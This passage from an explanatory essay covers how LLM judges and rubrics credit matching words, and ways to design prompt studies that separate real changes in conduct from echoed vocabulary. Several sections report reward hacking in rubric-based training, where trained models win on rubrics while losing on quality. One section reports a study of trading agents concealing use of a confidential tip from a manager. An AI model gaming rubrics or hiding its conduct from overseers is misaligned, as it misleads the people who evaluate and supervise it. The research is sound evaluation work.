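| An answer that avoids the query's words, calling goldfish "orange cyprinids" | Mostly 1 or 2, rarely 3 |
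| A remark that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | Qwen mostly gave 0, Gemma about the same as for the answer |
| The query itself | Gemma mostly gave 3, Mistral and Qwen were much less affected |

A 2 seems right for the passages in the first row, though Yu and colleagues consider the grades there too low. TREC's scale reserves a 2 for an answer hidden in unrelated text, which describes these passages well. Gemma's grading is harder to defend, because it graded a repeated question higher than a correct answer.

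Inserted words affect stronger models less, both in the 2024 tests and in these, but they still have an effect. None of these experiments included the strongest models available in late 2026, which may well give little credit for a pasted query. Compassion could still be harder for them to judge, because a judge can check whether a passage answers a question, but an expression of sympathy is part of what compassion looks like in text.

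### Measuring the credit with edited pairs

All these tests compare a text with the same text plus one feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, turn the idea into a general measure. They apply it to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A counterfactual pair is two answers to the same request that differ only in one attribute, such as a closing "Hope this helps!". With $n$ pairs and a score $s$, the bias towards attribute $A$ is the average difference:

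$$\text{bias}(A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(\text{answer}_i \text{ with } A) - s(\text{answer}_i \text{ without } A)\right]$$

A positive number isn't a fault if the attribute makes answers better. Wang and colleagues therefore require a second condition, that a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time. Language models made the edits, with instructions to change as little as possible. The researchers used three models from different companies so that the result couldn't come from one model's tendencies.

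Skywork-V2-8B, then the top reward model on a leading benchmark, often preferred answers with extra spaces between the words. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding made-up details raised its reward by 2.52 on average, though a stronger judge preferred those versions in only 16% of pairs. Of 17 suspected biases that reached the final test, 10 held up. Some preferences depended on the topic. For example, the model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of requests, so a bias measured on one kind of request may not apply to another.

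The same method can measure how many points a judge gives for a rubric term. Suppose a rubric credits answers that acknowledge uncertainty. A researcher takes five baseline answers and adds the sentence "As with any question, there is some uncertainty here" to each. The added sentence identifies no particular doubt, so it shouldn't earn any credit. The invented scores below are out of 100.

| Answer | Without the sentence | With it | Difference |
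|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 56 | +15 |
| 2 | 58 | 66 | +8 |
| 3 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| 5 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Average | 61.2 | 68.2 | +7 |

The standard error of that average is about 3.1 points, so five pairs are too few. A hundred pairs with the same spread would reduce it to 0.7 points.

The sentence also makes each answer longer. To measure the effect of length, the researcher adds a sentence of similar length that is unrelated to the rubric, such as "Thank you for taking the time to write in today." If that raises the average by 3 points, only 4 of the 7 points come from mentioning uncertainty.

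Suppose an intervention prompt raised the average score from 60 to 73, and an empty sentence of this kind appears in 80% of the answers with the prompt and 5% of those without. If the sentence adds 7 points to the prompted answers, as it did to the edited ones, it accounts for (0.80 − 0.05) × 7 = 5.25 of the 13 points. The other 7.75 could come from better conduct, other echoes or other biases. The researcher can check the 7-point assumption by deleting the sentence from the prompted answers and scoring them again.

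Human judges should decide whether the sentence improves an answer, because the stronger judge that Wang and colleagues used is also a language model and may reward the same words.

A judge that ignored the answers would show no bias on such pairs, so judges also need a test in which the substance changes and the score should change too. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates both kinds of test automatically. Some of its edits reverse the meaning of an answer, and others only paraphrase it, reformat it or change its length.

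### Predicting the verdict without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict can be predicted from the text of the rubric alone. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote the criteria. Four models answered, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, judged whether each answer met each criterion. The researchers trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.50. A classifier trained on a second benchmark, about research questions, also did better than chance.

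Even a perfect judge could produce this result. Suppose 90% of answers meet the easy half of the criteria and 10% meet the hard half. A classifier that recognises which criteria are hard will be right 90% of the time. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain their finding, and they ran two further experiments to address this.

In the first experiment, another model wrote two answers to each of 493 conversations, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the good answer and failed the bad one in only 37.7% of pairs. It did the opposite in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would get 25% of pairs right, so this judge was only moderately better than chance. In the second experiment, the researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and kept the answer the same. The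 verdict changed as it should have in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

The small model that wrote the answers and the reversed criteria may have caused some of these failures, although the researchers inspected its work. A stronger judge would probably do much better. In the second experiment, the judge's usual error was to say that the answer failed both the criterion and its opposite, so the result is not evidence that the judge gives credit too generously for words.

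A judge whose scores depend more on the rubric than on the answers doesn't favour either condition of a prompt study, because both conditions have the same rubric. It makes real differences between them look smaller, so the study could miss an improvement in conduct. This flaw wouldn't explain any gain the study did find.

### Models trained to satisfy a rubric

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, where training can amplify even a judge's slight tendency to give credit for words alone. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a failure called "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high mark on a criterion for empty assurances, generic safety advice or defensive qualifications when the required content is entirely missing. The ibuprofen reply that included the words "real uncertainty" but left out the bleeding would get vacuous credit from such a judge.

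*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces superficial success to two causes. Sometimes the judge used in training gives credit for criteria that stronger judges reject, and sometimes it applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important, such as factual precision or brevity. To study the second cause, the researchers compared a model before and after training. Frontier judges preferred the trained model when they scored with the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the original when they compared overall quality without it. Using a stronger judge in training reduced this reversal but didn't eliminate it, so a stronger judge won't fix a prompt study whose rubric omits what matters.

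*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a measure that prompt researchers could adopt. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade the model's answers. The "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects. In a prompt study that weights all criteria equally, this fraction might be 5% at baseline and 15% under the intervention prompt. If the two judges otherwise agree, 10 percentage points of the gain come from criteria that the stronger judge rejects. If the fraction were 5% in both conditions, it would not affect the difference between their scores.

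*Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Vacuous credit is probably less extreme in prompt studies, because the model never trains against the judge.

### Length, tone and the judge's own style

An intervention prompt changes more than an answer's vocabulary, and judges may react to the other changes too. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a combined bias and random noise. In a comparison of two large sets of answers, the noise mostly averages out:

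$$\text{gain in score} \approx \text{change in quality} + \text{change in bias}$$

The paper lists several biases, including biases toward long answers, flattery, and assurances that the answer is good, and warns that they are entangled and hard to isolate.

Length is the easiest feature to test. Yu and colleagues had a model shorten and expand passages without changing their meaning. All four judges gave the shortened passages lower grades. Expansion tended to raise the grades of poor passages but sometimes lowered those of good ones. Switching between active and passive voice made no systematic difference. In the contemplative pilot, the baseline answers included one-sentence refusals, so length plausibly explains some of the gain.

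According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), LLM judges often confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Warmth could likewise raise an answer's marks for other qualities, and a confident tone may do the same. The made-up details that Skywork-V2-8B rewarded would have made an answer sound better informed. Wang and colleagues suspect that such rewards are one reason training makes models more convincing.

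Evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges favour text from their own model. The 2026 review by Alaofi and colleagues cites a study in which Google's models, acting as judges, favoured search systems that used a language model to rank results, but graded passages rewritten by a language model about the same as the originals. When one model writes both sets of answers, this preference matters only if the prompt moves the answers closer to or further from the judge's own style.

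Adding judges from other companies should dilute such a preference. However, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) point out in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that judges with similar training data may agree for the same wrong reason.

### One overall mark or a checklist

LLM judges seem less prone to these biases when asked a narrow question than when asked to rate an answer in general. Yu and colleagues found some support for this, as their judges graded 19% to 45% of passages too high on a yes-or-no scale, compared with 45% to 67% on the four-point scale. Part of the difference is unavoidable because a scale with more steps has more ways to grade too high.

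A test with financial advertisements suggests the opposite. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, had gpt-oss-120B decide whether promotions for cryptoassets complied with two British rules. One requires promotions to be fair, clear and not misleading, and the other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. The judge also received example statements for each rule. Those for the Consumer Duty included short facts, such as that the client can absorb a total loss, while those for the fairness rule described broad qualities, such as presenting a fair picture.

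Sarkar then inserted compliant-sounding phrases into promotions that broke the rules. The judge's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.92 on the fairness rule and from 0.74 to 0.27 on the Consumer Duty.

That drop overstates the effect of the phrases, because the original set seems to have been about half compliant, while the altered Consumer Duty promotions all broke the rule. The published scores imply that the judge correctly rejected about 48% of non-compliant promotions before the phrases were added and 27% afterwards. Only 28 promotions were altered across both rules, and Sarkar alone decided the correct verdicts. A statement that the client can absorb a loss is also more than a keyword, because it would be relevant if true, and the judge had no way to check it.

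Even so, the broad standard held up better because adding a phrase can't make a misleading advertisement fair. A criterion is harder to game when an answer must do more to meet it, and a narrow criterion can require very little. One empty sentence may satisfy "acknowledges uncertainty", for example. A nugget such as the danger of bleeding from taking ibuprofen with warfarin is even narrower, but an answer can meet it only by giving the warning.

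A checklist misses any criterion its author forgot to include, so the trained model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* could win on the rubric but lose on overall quality. An overall comparison can catch this, although a judge making one can be more easily swayed by a pleasant tone. Because the two methods fail differently, a gain that appears on the checklist but not in the overall comparison is suspect.

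### Human graders and keywords

Alaofi and colleagues cite research on crowd workers and other assessors as evidence that matching words influence human judgements of relevance as well as LLM judgements. *Label Effects* (2026) found a related weakness for labels that say whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label when deciding how far to trust the text, and language models also gave more attention to the label than to the content.

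Human graders are therefore an imperfect standard, but the LLM judge's errors still matter. A tired crowd worker who skims for keywords is unlikely to call a hundred random words a perfect answer, as GPT-4 did. Shared weaknesses also make agreement between people and LLM judges less reassuring. If both give marks for the word "compassion", they will agree closely about answers that contain it even though both are wrong.

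Researchers can give human raters the same edited pairs to test whether they also reward the added words. If the empty sentence about uncertainty raises the judge's score by 7 points but leaves human scores unchanged, researchers can use the human scores to correct the judge's. More human ratings of the same kind won't help if people also give the sentence 7 points.

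## Designs that vary the prompt

Inserting an empty sentence into finished answers shows how many points a judge gives for words alone. It can't show which part of an intervention prompt raised the scores, because a prompt about compassion also adds length, sets a serious tone, and includes instructions about conduct. Researchers can separate the effects of these features by running the same tasks with prompts that each keep only some of them.

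### Five control prompts

Suppose the intervention prompt is "Respond with compassion and acknowledge uncertainty." Here is an invented control of each kind, shortened to fit a table:

| Control | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | "Write in complete sentences and use consistent punctuation." | The length, the tone and the presence of an instruction |
| Vocabulary only | "The library has new displays on compassion and uncertainty. It closes at six." | The rubric's words |
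| Instruction only | "Work out what is worrying the person and address it. Say which parts of your answer could be wrong." | The request |
| Reversed | "Do not respond with compassion, and do not acknowledge uncertainty." | The rubric's words, with the opposite request |
| Rubric as prompt | "Graders will check whether your answer shows compassion, acknowledges uncertainty, gives a sound next step and names the main danger." | The scoring criteria |

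The placebo shows how much any prompt of this kind would raise the score. If a model averages 56 with no prompt, 60 with the placebo and 75 with the intervention, the intervention raises the average by 19 points. The placebo raises it by 4, which leaves 15 points for the intervention's content.

A vocabulary-only prompt should neither ask for the conduct nor describe it. A passage about a nurse whose compassion comforted a patient would contain a word from the rubric, but it would also give the model an example to imitate. An instruction-only prompt has to avoid close synonyms as well as the rubric's words. The model may still write "compassion" even though the prompt doesn't include it, so researchers should count how often it does.

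The reversed prompt, which tells the model to avoid compassion, tests whether the model responds to the words or to their meaning. If it raises the score from 60 to 66, just mentioning compassion seems to earn points. If it lowers the score to 45, the model is following the instruction. But the low score doesn't show whether the judge is scoring compassionate behavior or just the word, because a model that avoids compassion will probably avoid the word too.

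### Words and instructions in a two-by-two design

Crossing the vocabulary with the instruction gives four prompts. The placebo has neither, and the intervention has both. Suppose the average scores are:

| | No instruction | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric vocabulary | 60 | 65 |
| Rubric vocabulary | 68 | 75 |

The vocabulary alone adds 8 points and the instruction alone adds 5. If the two simply added up, the intervention would score 73. It scores 75, so the last 2 points come from their combination, which statisticians call an interaction:

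$$\text{interaction} = (75 - 65) - (68 - 60) = 2$$

The 15-point gain over the placebo therefore splits into 8 points from the vocabulary alone, 5 from the instruction alone, and 2 more from combining them. The vocabulary adds 10 points instead of 8 when the instruction is already in place, so a report should give all four means as well as the split.

The 8 points for vocabulary may or may not be echo. A model that has just read the word "compassion" may write more considerately, because that word tends to occur in considerate text. Researchers can check by deleting the borrowed words from the vocabulary-only answers and scoring them again. If the average falls from 68 to 61, the judge was mostly giving credit for the words themselves. If it stays at 68, the answers must differ in some other way.

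The 5 points for the instruction are better evidence of changed conduct, since that prompt contained none of the rubric's words for the model to copy. They are still evidence only of instructed behaviour, because the prompt asked for what the rubric rewards. Other results would call for other readings:

| Neither | Vocabulary only | Instruction only | Both | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
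| 60 | 75 | 60 | 75 | The words produce the whole gain, through echo or by changing conduct |
| 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 | The request produces the whole gain, and the rubric's words are unnecessary |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 75 | Neither works alone, perhaps because the words make the request clear |
| 60 | 74 | 74 | 75 | Either is enough, or the scores are close to a ceiling |

### How many answers the comparison needs

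With a standard deviation of σ, the number of answers per condition needed to detect a difference of δ is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for a false finding, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a standard deviation of 15 and a difference of 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 225 / 25, or about 140.

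An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate has twice the variance of a single difference and needs twice as many answers. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 280 answers in each of the four cells, or more than 1,100 in all. Detecting the 2-point interaction in the example would take about 1,760 per cell. Most prompt studies are far too small to detect an interaction of that size, so researchers should treat it as unknown.

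Giving every condition the same tasks reduces the sample size needed, because it removes the variation that comes from some tasks scoring higher than others under any prompt. If ρ is the correlation between a task's scores under two prompts, the variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − ρ. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 140 tasks per condition if the conditions use unrelated tasks. With shared tasks, it takes about 70 if ρ is 0.5 and about 28 if ρ is 0.8. Detecting the interaction takes about 140 shared tasks if ρ is 0.5 and about 56 if ρ is 0.8, assuming the correlation is the same between all four prompts. The same model has to answer each task four times, once per prompt.

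Comparing many prompts raises the smallest difference a test can detect, because the test must correct for the number of comparisons. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, calculates that a paired test on 100 items can detect a difference as small as 0.28 standard deviations. After correction for the 666 possible pairs among 37 models, the smallest detectable difference is 0.48. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, those figures are 4.2 and 7.2 points. An intervention, five controls and a baseline make only 21 pairs, but it still helps to choose the few comparisons that matter before collecting any answers. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every pair, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out.

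Researchers can also sample several answers to each task. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. But repeated answers to one task resemble each other, so they add less information than answers to new tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) had models repeat each programming task 13 times. The variance was 2.4 to 12.4 times as large as it would have been with independent answers, so at the upper end 13 answers gave about as much information as one.

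In that study, one model's correctness was 27.6 points higher after a change of wording, but the comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points. Even an effect that large could therefore go undetected, and the data could not establish whether the wording made a difference.

### When a placebo does almost as well

*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (İşcan, 2026) tested a prompt based on the ideas of Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. The prompt tells a model to treat each program it writes as a conjecture, design severe tests for it and revise it before answering. One control kept the prompt's Popperian headings but removed the procedure beneath them. A placebo of equal length gave ordinary programming advice with no Popperian content.

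A program ran each answer against hundreds of tests per problem, so no judge could give credit for philosophical language. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, at least one success in eight attempts | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 95.1% |
| Headings only | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Full Popperian prompt | 56.7% | 95.7% |
| Placebo | 54.3% | 96.9% |

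Sonnet solved nearly everything without help, which left little room for any prompt to improve its results. On the small model, the full prompt produced a gain of 22 points, the headings alone produced the same gain, and the placebo produced a gain of 19.5 points. If the study had compared the full prompt only with a baseline, the result would have looked like a success for Popper's method.

İşcan attributes the gain to the structure that all three prompts impose. That is plausible, but the placebo also contained sound advice, so the comparison can't separate structure from advice. Formatting may also explain part of the gain, because the headings-only prompt included rules for the output, and the checking program had to find the function in each answer before running it. With the full prompt, the small model solved 37.2% of problems at the first attempt, more than it solved in eight attempts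 without a prompt. The baseline may have been low for a basic reason, such as answers in a form that the program couldn't read.

This model scored 2.4 points higher with the full prompt than with the placebo, with a 95% interval from −4.3 to +9.2, so the study doesn't rule out a useful benefit from Popper's method. An early trial on seven problems had suggested a 14-point advantage over no prompt for the larger model, but that advantage shrank to 0.6 points on 163 problems.

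On three hand-written design cases scored by an LLM judge, however, answers averaged 4.6 out of 20 with no prompt, 9.1 with the headings and 14.4 with the full prompt. İşcan also had the judge score a dummy answer that contained Popperian labels but no code or procedure. The dummy answer received 10 out of 20, compared with 14 for real answers written under the corresponding prompt. The judge and the test program were used on different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a study that relied on the judge would have found a clear advantage for the full prompt over its headings.

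The design also included a reversed prompt, which told the model to look for confirmation instead of refutation. İşcan never ran the resulting answers through the tests, so it is unknown how reversing the method affects correctness.

A follow-up, İşcan's *Form, Not Content?* (2026), credits a prompt's content only if the prompt beats first the baseline and then a placebo of the same form. The study gave small models four attempts at each of 40 programming tasks that they had failed. One retry prompt contained information about past errors, and a placebo kept its layout without that information. The models solved 10 tasks with the real prompt and 12 with the placebo. The difference is too small to show that the placebo works better, and İşcan did not test whether the two prompts were equivalent.

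### Controls that changed the conclusion

Some prompts have effects that a placebo lacks. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing links between unrelated things. The placebo was about as long and, in some tasks, asked only for attention to both groups and a clear, properly formatted choice. It produced smaller or inconsistent changes in the models' internal activity, so length and generic instructions can't fully explain the reminder's effect on that activity. A study of conduct would need to make the same comparison on the models' answers.

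Random text is a cruder control, but it can overturn an explanation. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) examined the effect of adding worked examples to a prompt. One hypothesis was that the examples distort a model's internal representations, so models with larger shifts should do worse. The researchers used random text of matching length to separate the effect of content from that of length. With this control, models with larger shifts tended to do better on one task (a rank correlation of 0.65, p = 0.043). The control required one extra pass through the model per example.

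A placebo comparison can also be too small to detect a modest benefit. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), two judge models were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with a real explanation and 45.8% with a placebo. The baseline had only 120 decisions and the other conditions had 240 each. If the decisions were independent, the study could reliably detect only a benefit of at least about 16 points over the baseline, so it can't show that real explanations help no more than placebos.

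### Changing a sentence at a time

Researchers can change one sentence of a prompt and keep the rest, instead of writing a whole control prompt. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with a scenario in which an AI trading system has acted on a confidential tip and a manager later receives a report on the trade. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, had to say whether they had received non-public information. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the answer that concealed this before the software picked an answer.

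One pair of prompts differed only in whether Amy already knew about the tip. On average, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when she didn't know, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. The difference depended heavily on the question's wording, so a study that used only one phrasing would have reported either a very large effect or almost none. With positively phrased questions, the difference was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. With negatively phrased ones, it was 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen.

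Another comparison comes close to testing whether models respond to a prompt's vocabulary or to its instruction. Shkolnikov gave the trading system the objective of maximising quarterly returns, and varied whether concealment would protect its gains or forfeit them. A model pursuing returns should conceal less when concealment costs money. In one set of comparisons, stating the objective raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, and still raised it by 3 when concealment forfeited them. For Qwen, the figures were 9 and 4. The stated objective may have made the models write like a ruthless trader without making them pursue it. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory, because the models had not reliably registered which payoff applied.

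In the last experiment, each successive prompt described more of the conduct being measured. The first gave only a role, the second added a motive for concealment, and the third added the tactic of describing the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic to the motive raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Compassion studies could similarly tell the model first that it is a counsellor, then that the person is frightened, and finally that it should respond with compassion. If most of the gain comes from the final step, the model is mainly following that instruction.

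*How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* compares prompts that favour different answers. Three small models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. One prompt emphasised support, another contradiction and a third uncertainty, and a neutral prompt was the baseline. Because every pair had a known answer, the researchers could tell whether a prompt improved a model's judgements or just made it use the suggested label more often.

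The contradiction prompt made Mistral-7B answer "contradiction" 10 percentage points more often, and most of the additional answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.0%. The uncertainty prompt made the same model use the label for open cases 24 points more often, but only about 6 of those points were correct answers, and accuracy fell to 52.0%. A rubric that credited acknowledged uncertainty would have counted the increased use of that label as an improvement.

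### Telling the model the criteria

Pasting the rubric into the prompt shows how much a model's score rises just from being given the grading criteria, which gives researchers a baseline for judging the intervention. If a compassion prompt raises the score by 15 points and the pasted rubric raises it by 16, a plain list of criteria works about as well as the prompt's philosophical content. If the pasted rubric raises it by only 4, the compassion prompt had an effect that access to the criteria doesn't explain.

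Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, ran something close to this control. They condensed the physician-written rubrics for one part of HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, into 29 general criteria. They then added the relevant ones to GPT-5's prompt for each conversation and scored its answers with the original rubrics:

| Quality scored | Without criteria | With criteria | Gain |
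|---|---|---|---|
| Context awareness | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Communication | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Instruction following | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Completeness | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

The gains differ so much that an average would hide the most useful information. One criterion tells the model to point out missing information and ask for it. GPT-5 could evidently do this already, which probably explains much of the rise in context awareness. A complete answer, by contrast, requires knowledge of what belongs in it, which a general reminder doesn't supply. In a prompt study, a gain on a criterion like context awareness would be weak evidence that the intervention did more than remind the model.

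The criteria in Yang and colleagues' prompt came from rubrics of the same kind as the final rubrics, so the two overlap. Yang and colleagues nonetheless describe their evaluation as avoiding circularity, because physicians wrote the final rubrics. The criteria in the prompt also raised scores on a second medical benchmark with a different rubric, which suggests that some of them are good advice regardless of the rubric.

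Pasting a rubric into the prompt doesn't necessarily produce the highest score a model can reach by knowing the criteria. GPT-5 scored 0.60 overall on the same part of HealthBench with only the relevant criteria in its prompt and 0.49 with all 29. Researchers who paste in a long rubric and see little gain should try a shorter version before they conclude that the intervention did more than supply the criteria.

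Even without training, a rubric can strongly affect what a small model writes. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B either a physician's rubric or an ideal answer as its system prompt. They measured how much each changed the probabilities the model assigned to the words of an answer it had written with neither. The rubric changed them 1.7 times as much as the ideal answer did. This is a reason to expect large effects from prompts that name a rubric's criteria, though it doesn't show that answers written with the rubric would have scored higher.

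### Whether any prompt can be a placebo

A sugar pill contains nothing that acts on the disease, but every word of a prompt can affect a model's output. A critic could therefore argue that placebo prompts don't exist, and that each comparison is only between two treatments. Good evidence supports the premise. İşcan cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to spacing, separators and capital letters shifted accuracy by up to 76 points. In the follow-up to the contemplative pilot, opening a conversation with arithmetic made a model's answers to dangerous requests safer.

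The conclusion doesn't follow, because a placebo can have an effect as long as it lacks the ingredient that the researchers credit. If a prompt about punctuation raises a compassion score by 4 points, the researchers need to subtract those 4 points from the intervention's gain before they credit compassion. The main risk is a badly chosen placebo. Confusing text might lower the score and make the intervention look better than it is, while good advice might raise the score and hide a real benefit. Running the baseline as well would reveal either problem.

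Using several placebos makes the result depend less on the choice of any one. Suppose five of them, on punctuation, layout, spelling, paragraph length and units of measurement, average 57, 59, 60, 62 and 62. Their mean is 60 and their standard deviation is about 2.1. If such averages follow a normal distribution, a sixth placebo would fall within about 6.4 points of 60 in 95% of cases, allowing for the sample of only five. An intervention that scores 75 is well outside that range. One that scores 65 beats all five placebos, but another placebo could have done as well.

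Collecting more answers under the same five prompts wouldn't solve this, since it would measure the effects of those prompts more precisely without showing the effects of others. Likewise, the intervention needs several wordings, because a result from one paragraph about compassion may depend on a single phrase. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* recommends families of paraphrases to separate the effect of a meaning from the effect of its wording.

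Using several placebos only partly addresses the objection, because they may all share a feature that affects the answers. All five in the example tell the model to take care over its writing. If taking care improves the answers, comparing the intervention with these placebos will leave out that part of its benefit. The comparison still shows whether compassion adds anything to a request to write carefully, but someone deciding whether to use the prompt also needs to know its full effect against the baseline.

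The surrounding text can matter as much as the placebo. İşcan also cites work by Akli and colleagues in which vocabulary changes lowered programming scores by 7.1% on average when task descriptions were brief, but by only 0.2% when they were detailed. Companies should therefore test the intervention and each placebo inside the full system prompt they plan to use.

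## Designs that change what is measured

Control prompts show which part of an intervention raised a score, but the score still comes from the original rubric. A rubric that gives marks for the word "compassion" does so under every prompt. Researchers can instead keep the prompt and measure something a model can't easily raise by repeating its instructions. Each of these measures has a weakness, and some miss part of the effect researchers are looking for.

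### Rewording the answers before grading

The option that takes the least work is to remove the prompt's terms from existing answers and grade those answers again. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and the gaps can reveal which condition an answer came from. It is better to have a second model paraphrase every answer from both conditions, keeping each claim, warning and recommendation but avoiding a list of words from the prompt and the rubric. The paraphrasing model shouldn't see the rubric itself, because it might add what the rubric rewards.

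Small edits to wording can affect a judge, and so can layout. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge worse at recognising it as its own. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges strongly preferred answers with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. An intervention prompt that happens to produce more bullet points could score higher for its formatting alone, so the paraphrase should put both conditions into the same format.

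Paraphrasing can also remove real conduct, because some conduct consists of words. The good reply about ibuprofen tells the woman that she was right to check. A model told to write plainly might cut this as padding, and she would lose some reassurance. Expressions of uncertainty are even easier to lose. Changing "regular use can interact with warfarin" to "regular use interacts with warfarin" makes a careful claim overconfident.

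Researchers can measure how much paraphrasing shrinks real differences in quality. Suppose counsellors who haven't seen the prompt write a good reply and a mediocre one to each of 50 messages. If the judge scores the good replies 20 points higher before paraphrasing and 16 points higher afterwards, paraphrasing preserves about 80% of a real difference.

### A rubric written without sight of the prompt

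Independent tests are valuable here for the same reason as in education. The rubric's authors should know the tasks and what the assistant is for, but not the intervention prompt or the hypothesis. The researchers who write the prompt shouldn't see the rubric until they have collected every answer.

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool that supports part of this procedure. Experts read answers in random order with the systems' names hidden, and they highlight or note what matters before a model makes any suggestion. They label each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The model then puts their notes into consistent wording and checks each answer for those points, but it can't add points of its own. Dietz explains that the experts go first because people who see a machine's proposal first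 tend to accept it. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't test whether it produces more valid scores.

A prompt study would have to change two features of this tool. The experts get ideas for the rubric from the answers they read, so if half of those answers come from a compassion prompt, the prompt's vocabulary can enter the rubric. Having the experts read only baseline answers, or answers written by people, would avoid this. The tool also lets experts adjust the weights after they see how the systems rank, which would let their expectations influence the scores. In a prompt study, they should set the weights before any scoring.

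Keeping a rubric secret doesn't prevent guessing, as Crucible showed when it guessed correctly about the Bayer lawsuit. Once the rubric is open, researchers should calculate its overlap weight and report the gain separately for criteria that the prompt names. Publishing the rubric also lets the next team borrow from it when writing a prompt. Dietz and colleagues recommend sharing tests through platforms that support blinded evaluation, which would keep a test useful for longer.

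The main weakness of a hidden rubric is that the outsiders who write it may leave out what the prompt improves. Pharmacists writing criteria for the ibuprofen question might cover doses and interactions but not the woman's fear. A gain of zero on their rubric would then be weak evidence that the prompt had not made the answers more compassionate.

### A gain of 15 points that shrinks

Suppose a model answers 200 requests with and without a compassion prompt. The researchers score the answers in three ways:

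| Scoring | Baseline | With the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric, original wording | 58 | 73 | 15 |
| Original rubric, paraphrased answers | 56 | 62 | 6 |
| Hidden rubric, original wording | 61 | 66 | 5 |

If the score difference between the two answers to a request has a standard deviation of 15 points, each gain has a standard error of 15 / √200, or about 1.1, so the gains of 6 and 5 are both well above zero. The prompt probably did more than add the rubric's words, although longer answers or a more confident tone could still explain part of either gain.

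The 9 missing points cannot all be attributed to borrowed wording, because paraphrasing also shrinks real differences. If it preserves 80% of a real difference, as in the counsellors' pairs, the remaining gain of 6 points implies a real difference of about 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 points before paraphrasing. The other 7.5 points of the original 15-point gain would then come from borrowed wording. This estimate is rough because it assumes that paraphrasing removed all the credit for wording and shrank every real difference by the same proportion.

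A gain of 15 points on the original rubric and 5 on the hidden one does not show that a third of the original gain was real, because points on the two rubrics are different units. If scores have a standard deviation of 16 on the original rubric and 8 on the hidden one, the effect sizes are 15 / 16 = 0.94 and 5 / 8 = 0.63. The effect size is then about a third smaller on the hidden rubric, while the gain in points is two thirds smaller.

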